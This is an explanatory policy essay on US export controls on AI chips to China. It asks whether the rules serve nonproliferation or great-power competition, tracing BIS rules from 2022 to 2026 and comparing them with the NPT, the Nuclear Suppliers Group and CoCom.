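# AI Chip Export Controls: Nonproliferation or Great-Power Competition?

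## What are the controls, and what are the two framings?

AI chips are high-performance processors that data centres use to train and run large AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale abroad, chiefly to China, through export controls, which require exporters to get a government licence before sending listed items to certain destinations, users or uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Some supporters of the controls liken AI chips to enriched uranium and want to keep a dangerous capability from spreading. Others want to keep the United States ahead of China. The two groups would often refuse the same sales, but they would not always allow the same exceptions.

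### Why chips are a point of control

Developers train frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, on tens of thousands of AI chips running for months. Compute is the computing power available for training or running models, and more of it generally yields a better model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute that goes into a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. Unlike algorithms and data, which can cross a border as files, chips are physical goods that officials can count, track and stop at a port.

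The most advanced chips come from one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. This concentration lets the United States and a few close allies influence who gets the inputs to advanced AI, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, an issue brief from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), reports that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, was selling fairly advanced chips by July 2022 without any of ASML's best machines. But the controls limited its output of these chips to the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, when it had planned for hundreds of thousands.

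Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model competitive with OpenAI's o1, after working with chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with US rules. DeepSeek's engineers had set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips. Yet its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem had never been money but the chip bans. Because every use of a model also takes compute, a country short of chips may build or copy a strong model and still be unable to run it at scale.

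### How a licence works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president authority over "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that BIS applies the act through regulations that include the Commerce Control List. An exporter finds the item on the list, notes why it is controlled, and checks whether that reason requires a licence for the destination, so the same chip may need a licence for one country but not another. The exporter must also check the buyer against the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organisations whose activities it considers contrary to US interests. If the exporter learns that a buyer intends certain uses, it must apply for a licence. The same rules cover resale from one foreign country to another and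 transfers within a country.

BIS then reviews the application under a policy it set in advance. Case-by-case review leaves the outcome open, while a presumption of denial means officials refuse unless they see a strong reason to approve. Some lawyers regard a presumption of denial as effectively an export ban.

TSMC makes Nvidia's leading chips in Taiwan, so these controls would achieve little if they covered only goods leaving American ports. US law therefore also covers some products made abroad. A foreign-made product is covered if it contains more than a minimal share of US content. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can be covered even with no US parts, if the manufacturer used US technology, software or equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS widened this rule in 2020 to cover any firm that used American tools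 to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In December 2024 BIS extended the rule across chips and chipmaking equipment, an expansion that CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* calls dramatic.

As of December 2026, exports of the most powerful chips to China still face a presumption of denial. Since January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has reviewed exports of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Few have arrived. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported a "very small quantity" by July. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported limited deliveries in August, under import licences that Beijing now issues.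 Since 19 November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has extended licensing to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. It also covers five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, the movement of chips to users or places for which they had no licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the data-centre threshold as 12 million units of processing performance. That is roughly 570 chips at the H200 category's upper limit.

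### The two framings

The nonproliferation framing is the view that the controls aim, or should aim, to limit how many actors can build AI capable of catastrophic harm. The competition framing is the view that they aim, or should aim, to keep the United States ahead of China in military, economic or technological power. Both definitions include "or should" because a person can believe that the United States is using the controls to compete and wish that it used them for nonproliferation.

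Hendrycks and colleagues make the best case for nonproliferation. In their view, AI could help small groups engineer pathogens or attack power grids, and in both fields the attacker has the advantage. A government can deter a rival state by threatening retaliation, but terrorists are less predictable, so it is safer to limit what they can do. Governments already limit access to fissile material and chemical precursors, and chips are also scarce, physical and hard to make. Even enemies can share an interest in such limits. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure Russian nuclear material because loose uranium threatened everyone. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Winter-Levy (2024) adds an argument that does not depend on terrorists, which is that each new developer at the frontier may leave all of them less room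 for testing and guardrails.

This argument has a gap when applied to terrorists, because a terrorist group doesn't need a training cluster if somebody else publishes a dangerous model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this point and pair chip controls with protection for weights and safeguards on the models themselves. Chip controls alone only keep a small group from training its own model, which is the route it is least likely to take.

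The case for competition starts from how much power AI may give a country. If AI agents can do skilled work, having more chips is like having more workers, and a lead in AI could speed up every kind of military research. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which puts commercial advances to military use, makes it hard to sell chips to Chinese companies without also supplying the military. McGuire (2025) told Congress that the success of semiconductor controls could determine whether the United States or China leads in future technologies. On this view, even a temporary chip shortage is worth imposing, provided it falls in the years when AI becomes decisive. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that those years could begin in 2026 or 2027.

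### Where *Superintelligence Strategy* puts chip controls

In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper remains the clearest attempt to keep the two aims apart. Its strategy consists of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

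Hendrycks and colleagues place export controls on chips under nonproliferation. The controls are part of "compute security", which aims to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and keep them from "terrorist groups and small pariah states". China comes under their other two headings, deterrence and competitiveness. Under deterrence, each power threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, which restrains China. Under competitiveness, they argue that the United States should build chip factories at home, because its supply depends on Taiwan and China might invade. They also suggest that China could become a partner in chip control, since it may come to track its chips like fissile material if the United States does so.

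They do not maintain this separation throughout. To illustrate smuggling, they imagine a Singapore facility that buys chips under a valid licence and reroutes them to China, which is neither a terrorist group nor a small pariah state. They also fault the advocates of unrestricted sales for being willing to supply "adversaries". Their passage on domestic factories ends by announcing a turn to "a restrictive rather than constructive AI chip strategy", but the next heading concerns visas for scientists. In practice, US policy consists largely of denying chips to a rival great power, which has no clear place in their scheme. If China counts as a rogue actor, the invitation to joint chip security makes little sense. If it does not, nonproliferation as they define it cannot be the reason for refusing it chips.

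### Other ways of dividing the debate

Winter-Levy sorts the participants by the export strategy they favor, especially toward countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. *Control* would confine advanced chips and models to a small group of allies. *Diffusion* would spread American technology quickly, before Chinese suppliers can establish themselves. *Leverage* would allow sales but attach conditions to them.

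None of these corresponds to only one framing. Supporters of control include both people who fear having too many careless developers at the frontier and security hawks who want to preserve a lead. Diffusion is largely a competitive strategy, yet it calls for selling more chips, so a looser rule doesn't prove that Washington has stopped competing. Some people who would sell even to China reason similarly, hoping to keep Chinese firms reliant on American suppliers. Leverage can serve either framing. The analysts Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe would ask buyers for incident reporting, protection of model weights and chip registries to prevent catastrophe. Others would ask for distance from Huawei, votes at the United Nations or military basing rights.

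The ICLE brief divides the debate by forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. If it arrives within two or three years, the controls will constrain China while it still lacks chips of its own. If it takes ten or more, China will probably have built its own chip industry by then, and the controls will have cost American firms revenue while hastening that result. The technology analyst Ben Thompson would drop the chip controls and tighten those on chipmaking equipment. Both sides judge success by China's position, so this is mostly an argument within the competition framing. It is indirectly relevant to nonproliferation, because a China that made plenty of good chips could also export them, and American refusals to sell would then stop very few buyers.

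### Five tests

The design of the controls has to distinguish the two framings, because neither strictness nor forecasts do. The answers to the five questions below depend on whether the aim is nonproliferation or great-power competition.

| Test | Nonproliferation framing predicts | Competition framing predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Whom do the controls deny? | Actors likely to misuse or lose dangerous AI, whatever their nationality | China, its companies abroad, and countries that chips might pass through on the way |
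| Can a denied party regain access by meeting safety conditions? | Yes | No |
| Does the supplier bind itself? | Yes, at least in part | No |
| Can a buyer trade money or concessions for access? | No | Yes, if the United States gains more than it gives up |
| Does danger or relative position set the threshold? | Danger | Relative position |

A supporter of either framing might refuse to sell chips to China, so the difference between the framings is easier to see in how they treat third countries. Someone worried about catastrophe would withhold chips from a friendly state with badly guarded data centres, even if nothing there ever reached China, while someone worried about China would let that state buy freely once nothing was leaking to China.

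The two aims probably differ most over safety conditions. Suppose a Chinese laboratory accepted safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting to verify permitted use, and tested its models as well as the best American laboratories do. Supporters of nonproliferation would consider that a success and a reason to sell it chips, while those focused on competition would still see a rival, perhaps a stronger one. This difference appears only when the conditions concern catastrophic harm, since a promise to keep chips away from the Chinese army would satisfy both camps.

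The prediction about self-restraint is less definite. If a capability is dangerous in anyone's hands, a supplier that denies it to others should also explain its own conduct. The nuclear powers did so, however weakly, when they promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to pursue disarmament. But Hendrycks and colleagues ask only for modest duties at home, such as government testing of safeguards, and rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain superpowers. A supplier that accepts no limits on itself therefore fits the competition framing better, while one that accepts a few could fit either.

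Payment is different, because a surcharge does not make a cluster of chips less dangerous. In 2025 the US government arranged to take 15% of the proceeds from sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and it later arranged a 25% charge on the H200. Such deals count against the nonproliferation framing, but they do not clearly support the great-power competition framing. According to the Congressional Research Service, some former officials objected that the deals bargained away national security. Revenue or a trade truce may also be a separate motive.

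Changes in a threshold over time make its purpose clearer. A limit based on danger should tighten as developers learn to get more from each chip, because a harmful model then needs less compute. A limit based on relative position should loosen as American chips improve, because older chips no longer threaten the lead. The purpose of a volume cap can be clear even before the cap changes. BIS caps H200-class shipments to China at half the number of the same product sold for use in the United States, which ties the limit to American sales rather than to a particular level of danger.

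One rule can still serve both aims, so officials who disagree about its purpose can agree on its text. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses ten thousand chips to a Chinese developer, it keeps one more actor from reaching the frontier and also protects the American lead. An observer cannot tell from the refusal which effect the officials wanted. The feared harms also overlap. The BIS rule of November 2026 lists weapons of mass destruction alongside advanced conventional weapons and cyber-espionage. Enforcement serves both aims too, since an inspector who looks for chips on their way to China also learns which ones have gone missing and might reach a more dangerous actor.

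## What do the rules and officials say the aim is?

Officials have justified the chip controls mainly by pointing to China's military, and often by arguing that the United States must stay ahead. Since the first rule, they have also cited weapons of mass destruction, which gives the nonproliferation framing some support. BIS does not include loss of control, meaning AI that people can no longer correct or shut down, among the reasons it gives at the start of its 2022, 2023 and November 2026 rules.

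### The 2018 Act and the people who proposed the controls

Congress wrote both aims, nonproliferation and great-power competition, into the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act's purposes include keeping items from contributing to weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, disruption of critical infrastructure, and military programmes that threaten the United States or its allies. They also include preserving American military superiority and strengthening the defence industry. Another clause ties national security to US leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. BIS can therefore cite the Act to defend a chip control under either aim.

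Some of the people who brought the idea of chip controls to Washington worried about AI catastrophe. Jason Matheny had written about reducing the risk of human extinction before he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in 2019. Its first funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also paid for much AI safety research. Matheny argued for chip controls in testimony to Congress in 2020. The same year, Saif Khan of CSET and Carrick Flynn proposed controls on chipmaking equipment. Matheny, Khan and another CSET researcher, Ben Buchanan, later joined the Biden administration.

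Their private motives do not show why the government acted, and much of the public argument was already about competition with China. Khan and Flynn called their paper *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. Matheny also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, which recommended in 2021 that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. An adviser who feared catastrophe might have supported that goal because a lead would give careful developers more time, but an official could approve the same policy without considering catastrophe. Matheny had left the White House by July 2022, three months before the first rule.

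Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the plainest account of the aim in a speech in September 2022. He rejected the old practice of staying only a couple of generations ahead and said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Under the fifth test, on whether danger or relative position sets the threshold, this aim is almost purely competitive.

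Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen described the aim more narrowly, saying in April 2023 that such measures were not meant to win an economic advantage or hold back China's modernisation. Her statement is compatible with Sullivan's if the lead that matters is military, though it is hard to see how the United States could hold the largest possible lead in chips without slowing China's modernisation. Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that a continued American lead in AI was fundamental to national security.

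### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

Three weeks after Sullivan's speech, BIS (2022) gave more specific reasons for its first rule. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. BIS wanted to limit China's ability to obtain chips and develop AI for such purposes.

The references to weapons of mass destruction support the nonproliferation framing less than they seem to. BIS cited an intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, and it noted that faster chips help engineers model nuclear explosions. But China already has nuclear weapons, so a larger or better arsenal, though dangerous, does not increase the number of actors who can cause a catastrophe. BIS did not raise the possibility that a terrorist group might use AI to make a weapon.

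BIS controlled the chips for "Regional Stability", one of several reasons for control in its regulations, and applied the new control only to China. It called the control unilateral and promised to replace it if a multilateral export control group adopted one. A separate anti-terrorism control covered Iran, Syria and North Korea, which are closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues call "small pariah states".

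BIS restricted China as a whole because its older controls applied when an exporter knew that a sale would contribute to a forbidden use, and military-civil fusion made such uses harder to identify. A supporter of nonproliferation could accept that reasoning, since it concerns what buyers might do with the chips. The licensing policy fits competition better, because most applications faced a presumption of denial and BIS offered Chinese developers no safety conditions they could meet to lift it. BIS made an exception for chipmaking items going to factories in China with owners from the United States or certain friendly countries, and would review those applications case by case.

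BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Under the first threshold, a chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the processing power of its A100 but cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second.

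BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) dropped connection speed from the threshold and extended the licence requirement to many more countries. It also covered any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the control by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. For most other buyers in the newly covered countries, BIS adopted a presumption of approval. If the aim is competition, we would expect officials to watch third countries but refuse mainly the rival and its companies, as they did here. But the embargoed group also includes Russia, Iran and North Korea, so the rule denied chips to several dangerous governments that have no prospect of overtaking the United States in AI.

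BIS again cited weapons of mass destruction and surveillance. It also raised a concern about relative military power, saying that China wanted AI models to help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS quoted the 2018 Act's language on technological leadership too, but as a reason to keep the controls narrow enough not to damage American companies.

### The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025

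The Biden administration came closest to nonproliferation in its last week, when BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* lists three tiers: 18 exempt allies, about 120 countries with caps on their imports, and a barred group that included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For most countries in the middle tier, the basic cap was equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s over three years.

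A middle-tier country could raise its cap by making an agreement with Washington. A company there could obtain a much larger allowance if it met standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff screening. These terms match what nonproliferation predicts on the second test, whether safety conditions can restore access. But companies from China or other embargoed countries could not qualify, however well they guarded their data centres.

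BIS also proposed to control model weights for the first time, covering unpublished weights of models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Jones Day's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the aim as reducing the chance that malicious actors would obtain advanced models. The proposal would have narrowed a gap in chip controls, which do not stop anyone from copying a trained model's weights.

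The White House gave both nonproliferation and competitive reasons. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance. It also argued that the world's AI should run "on American rails". In the BIS announcement, Under Secretary Alan Estevez spoke of dual-use models and the "responsible diffusion" of frontier AI.

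These warnings are about people misusing AI, but the administration had also considered loss of control. Biden's executive order of October 2023 included the ability to evade human control in its definition of potentially dangerous models. It also required American developers to report on models above the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The United States had therefore accepted a small duty of its own, which is relevant to the third test, whether the supplier binds itself. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, a week after BIS issued the Diffusion rule.

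BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion rule. Kharon, a firm that tracks sanctions and trade risks, reported that BIS thought the rule would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. New guidance focused more narrowly on China. Morrison Foerster notes that when BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, it also removed the category for model weights.

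### Selling the H20 and H200 to China

The government changed its position on Nvidia's H20 chip through letters and announcements, without publishing a new rule. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay below the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the chip to China, because a buyer might use the chips in a supercomputer. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August it arranged to take a share of the proceeds.

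The chip had not changed in those months. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the reversal to a trade agreement over rare-earth magnets. He also argued for selling China enough lesser chips to keep its developers dependent on American technology, an argument unrelated to how safely they would use the chips. On the fourth test, a buyer plainly could trade money or concessions for access.

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could also sell the H200, and BIS wrote the decision into its licensing policy the next month. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the measure of processing performance, more than three times the limit of 4,800 and nearly seven times the score of the H20. BIS set the ceiling for case-by-case review at 21,000, which excluded more powerful chips such as Nvidia's B200. The limit rose after American companies had moved on to better chips, as the competition framing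 predicts.

BIS required exporters to show that sales to China would not leave American customers short, and required buyers to have procedures to screen out forbidden users. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips' technical performance, but it had no role in testing the models that buyers would train on them. A Chinese developer could meet all these conditions without doing any work on AI safety.

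The government imposed the 25% charge as a tariff on chips that enter the United States before going on to China. The 2018 Act forbids it to charge fees for licence applications, which helps explain why it used a tariff.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent chips they could not buy. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that exemption by controlling the chips in the data centre. The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows about the centre's customers, and covers companies from other embargoed countries as well as China.

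The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the restriction would undermine such companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. Besides weapons and espionage, it listed cyberattacks, disinformation and the theft of algorithms as threats. The text uses "Super Intelligence" throughout because an executive order had replaced "artificial intelligence" with that term, so the wording doesn't indicate concern about superhuman systems.

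Three cases involving data centres in Malaysia, one of the five high-risk countries, show how the rule works. The second and third depend on the threshold of 12 million units.

| Case | Nonproliferation framing predicts | Competition framing predicts | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US-owned centre buys chips to serve American customers | Security conditions for the site, whoever owns it | Free purchase | Requires reports but no licence |
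| A Malaysian-owned centre rents more than 12 million units to a Chinese AI developer | Access if the developer accepts safeguards | Refusal | Requires a licence, which BIS considers case by case |
| A Chinese online retailer rents the same amount to recommend products | Access | Access if the concern is military, refusal if it is economic | Exempts the system from the data-centre licence |

The US-owned centre is exempt because its owner has its headquarters in the United States. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the exemption requires monthly reports. A nonproliferation argument for basing the exemption on headquarters is that American officials can more easily investigate and punish an American company. Yet a well-guarded Malaysian centre with the same customers would need a licence for its chips. The US-owned centre would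 still need the data-centre licence, which applies worldwide, if it rented more than 12 million units to a Chinese developer.

The Malaysian owner in the second case needs permission both to import new chips and to supply them to the Chinese developer. If it was already providing the service before the rule, it has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. It would not need the data-centre licence if it rented to a French or Indian developer instead, even one training an equally dangerous model. Case-by-case review allows BIS to approve a Chinese developer that accepts safeguards, or to approve one as part of a trade deal.

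The threshold is low for a rule about frontier training. At 16-bit precision, 12 million units equal 750,000 trillion operations per second. Even if every chip ran at full speed, a developer would need more than four years to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which the Diffusion rule controlled model weights. A low threshold can still serve safety, because running or adapting a dangerous model takes far less compute than training one. Morrison Foerster points out that operators must add up the compute of linked data centres, which makes it harder to divide a large project among several sites.

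The exemption for the retailer counts against the idea that the United States wants to hold back China's whole economy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security. However, large Chinese retailers and social media companies also develop AI models, and the same chips can often be used for both. The exemption therefore depends on knowing what a customer runs on its chips, and BIS had argued in 2022 that it was hard to establish how technology was used in China.

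### The split inside the administration

BIS normally drafts chip rules and then asks other agencies for comments, but BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written this rule and directed its release. In TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who favours strict controls, took the wording as evidence that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end".

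The dispute had centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but Megaspeed denies breaking any rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist and Commerce did not, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Days before the rule came out, Jensen Huang, a leading advocate of selling chips to China, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, thought the reports had weakened the case for sales. The scandal may therefore have influenced the rule's timing as much as any new assessment of AI did.

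In public, the two sides disagreed about how to deal with China, and neither emphasized catastrophic risk. Trump, who was leaving for talks with Xi Jinping, said one side wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable. He also said he had no plans to replace Lutnick, whose department must now process licence applications under a rule it reportedly did not want. The reaction in Congress was openly competitive. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcoming the rule as a way to protect "America's lead in the AI race".

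## How do the controls compare with nuclear nonproliferation?

In their design, the chip controls resemble CoCom more than the nuclear nonproliferation rules. CoCom was the body through which the Western allies coordinated export controls against the communist bloc during the Cold War, with the aim of keeping a rival behind. The main instruments of nuclear nonproliferation are the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), an informal group of governments that agree on conditions for nuclear exports. The nuclear rules set out how an importing country can qualify for what it wants to buy.

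### The NPT's bargain

The NPT gives nuclear-weapon states different duties from its other members (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

Under Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Under Article II, the other members promise not to receive, make or seek help in making them. Article III requires these members to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The safeguards cover all the material in a country's peaceful programme, including any it produced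 itself. Article III also bars all members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to make or process it, to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards will apply to the material.

In exchange, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment and knowledge for it as fully as possible. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline and provides for no inspections of the nuclear powers' arsenals.

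Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) still disagree about whether each side has kept its commitments. They review the treaty at a conference every few years, and the one in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran. According to *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026), the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each broke down over a single regional issue. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found that members were still divided in November over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

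### The suppliers' groups

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it had built with the help of Canadian and American technology. India had not broken the NPT, because it had never joined. The main nuclear exporters responded by meeting in London to agree on how to apply Article III of the treaty, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?* France had refused to sign the NPT. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* describes how Kissinger, the US secretary of state, won France over by promising that the group would act only by consensus. The group still makes all its decisions by consensus.

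The NSG keeps two control lists. Its trigger list covers items made for nuclear use, and an order for one triggers a demand for safeguards. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* adds that buyers must physically protect the material, accept controls on resale and keep the item out of any nuclear explosive. The other list covers dual-use goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* explains that the group drew it up in 1991 and 1992, after discovering that a member of the NPT (Iraq) had secretly bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to build items on the trigger list.

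In the same period the group adopted full-scope safeguards. Suppliers would sell trigger-list items to a non-nuclear state only if the IAEA could inspect all of its nuclear activities, not just the imported item. India could not meet this condition without giving up its weapons programme. In 2008, under pressure from Washington, the group exempted it. India put its civilian reactors under safeguards and kept its military ones outside them. The National Security Archive writes that the exception "haunts the nonproliferation regime". *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, from the Arms Control Association, reports that some members had been reluctant to grant the waiver, and that it commits suppliers to tell one another about the transfers they approve.

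China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2004. Because the group works by consensus, China can block any change to the guidelines, and it has used this power to keep India out.

CoCom, founded in 1949, had the simpler purpose of embargoing arms, nuclear items and industrial goods, including semiconductors, to the Soviet Union and its allies, and later to China. An exception needed every member's consent. CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it two years later. Wassenaar's members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods, but each government decides for itself what to license, and no member can veto another's sale. China is not a member, but Russia is, which makes Wassenaar an unlikely venue for the multilateral chip control that BIS said in 2022 it would accept in place of its own.

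| Regime | Target | Route to access | Suppliers' own duties | Verification | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | States without nuclear weapons in 1967 | Renounce the weapons and accept safeguards | Transfer no weapons, negotiate on disarmament | IAEA inspections | The members; each nuclear-weapon state can veto amendments |
| NSG | Mainly non-nuclear states | Accept safeguards on all nuclear activities (India is exempt) | Follow shared export guidelines | IAEA inspections | Members by consensus; each government issues its own licences |
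| CoCom | The communist bloc | An exception that every member approves | Keep to the shared embargo | Members' own checks | Members by unanimity |
| Wassenaar | No named country | A national licence | Report certain sales and refusals to other members | No inspectorate | Members by consensus on lists; each government on licences |
| Chip controls | China and other countries under a US arms embargo | A BIS licence, with no general route through safety conditions | No limit on American AI development | Exporters' and data centres' reports, some US checks | The US government |

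### How far chips resemble uranium

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argues for the comparison in detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He likens training a model to enriching uranium because both require an input that few can make and a large, expensive plant that is hard to hide. Each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, according to a count he cites, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot escape the controls for long by stockpiling them.

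These facts show that governments could control chips, perhaps more easily than they control nuclear goods, but not what the control would be for. A supply chain with one or two firms at each step would support an embargo on a rival just as well as it would support a safeguards system.

The comparison is weaker on how the technology is used. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that critics object most often to comparing a weapon with a general-purpose technology. Belfield replies that the chips in question are less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls need not affect most computing. That makes the problem smaller but doesn't solve it. An inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, and fuel for an ordinary power reactor is far below weapons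 grade. The same AI chip can train a model that designs drugs or one that helps design a pathogen, and it looks identical in both cases. Safeguards would have to track what the chips compute, which is harder and more intrusive than counting them.

Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to reach a given AI capability, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that this computation falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> in four years. A fixed limit on chips would therefore only delay a given capability. Belfield accepts that his proposals would make much less sense if large gains in efficiency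 broke the link between compute and capability.

The third difficulty is that the chip controls target China, which already trains models close to the frontier. If governments wrote an AI treaty on the NPT's pattern, with a cut-off date that sorted states by what they had already built, China would almost certainly be among the recognised powers. Under the NPT, such states were expected to stop the spread of nuclear weapons to others but could keep their own arsenals, whereas the chip controls are meant to hold back China's own AI development.

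### Rivals as partners, rivals as targets

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the core of the NPT together. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva, and they later became the treaty's depositaries along with Britain. They were in an arms race, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union was particularly worried about West Germany. The treaty mainly restrained third parties. The United States handled its rivalry with the Soviet Union separately, using CoCom during the same years to keep advanced technology from it.

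In an earlier attempt, the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to hand its nuclear monopoly to an international authority. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz discusses, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a scheme to make American dominance permanent. In their account, the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

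A defender of the chip controls can answer that the nuclear regime is also shaped by power politics. It lets five countries keep weapons that it forbids to everyone else, and no amendment can pass without the consent of all five. More than half a century after Article VI committed them to pursue disarmament negotiations, none of them has disarmed. The NSG waived its main rule for India, which Washington wanted as a friend, partly to counterbalance China. If a regime can protect its leading members' advantage and still count as nonproliferation, protecting the American lead in chips should not disqualify the chip controls.

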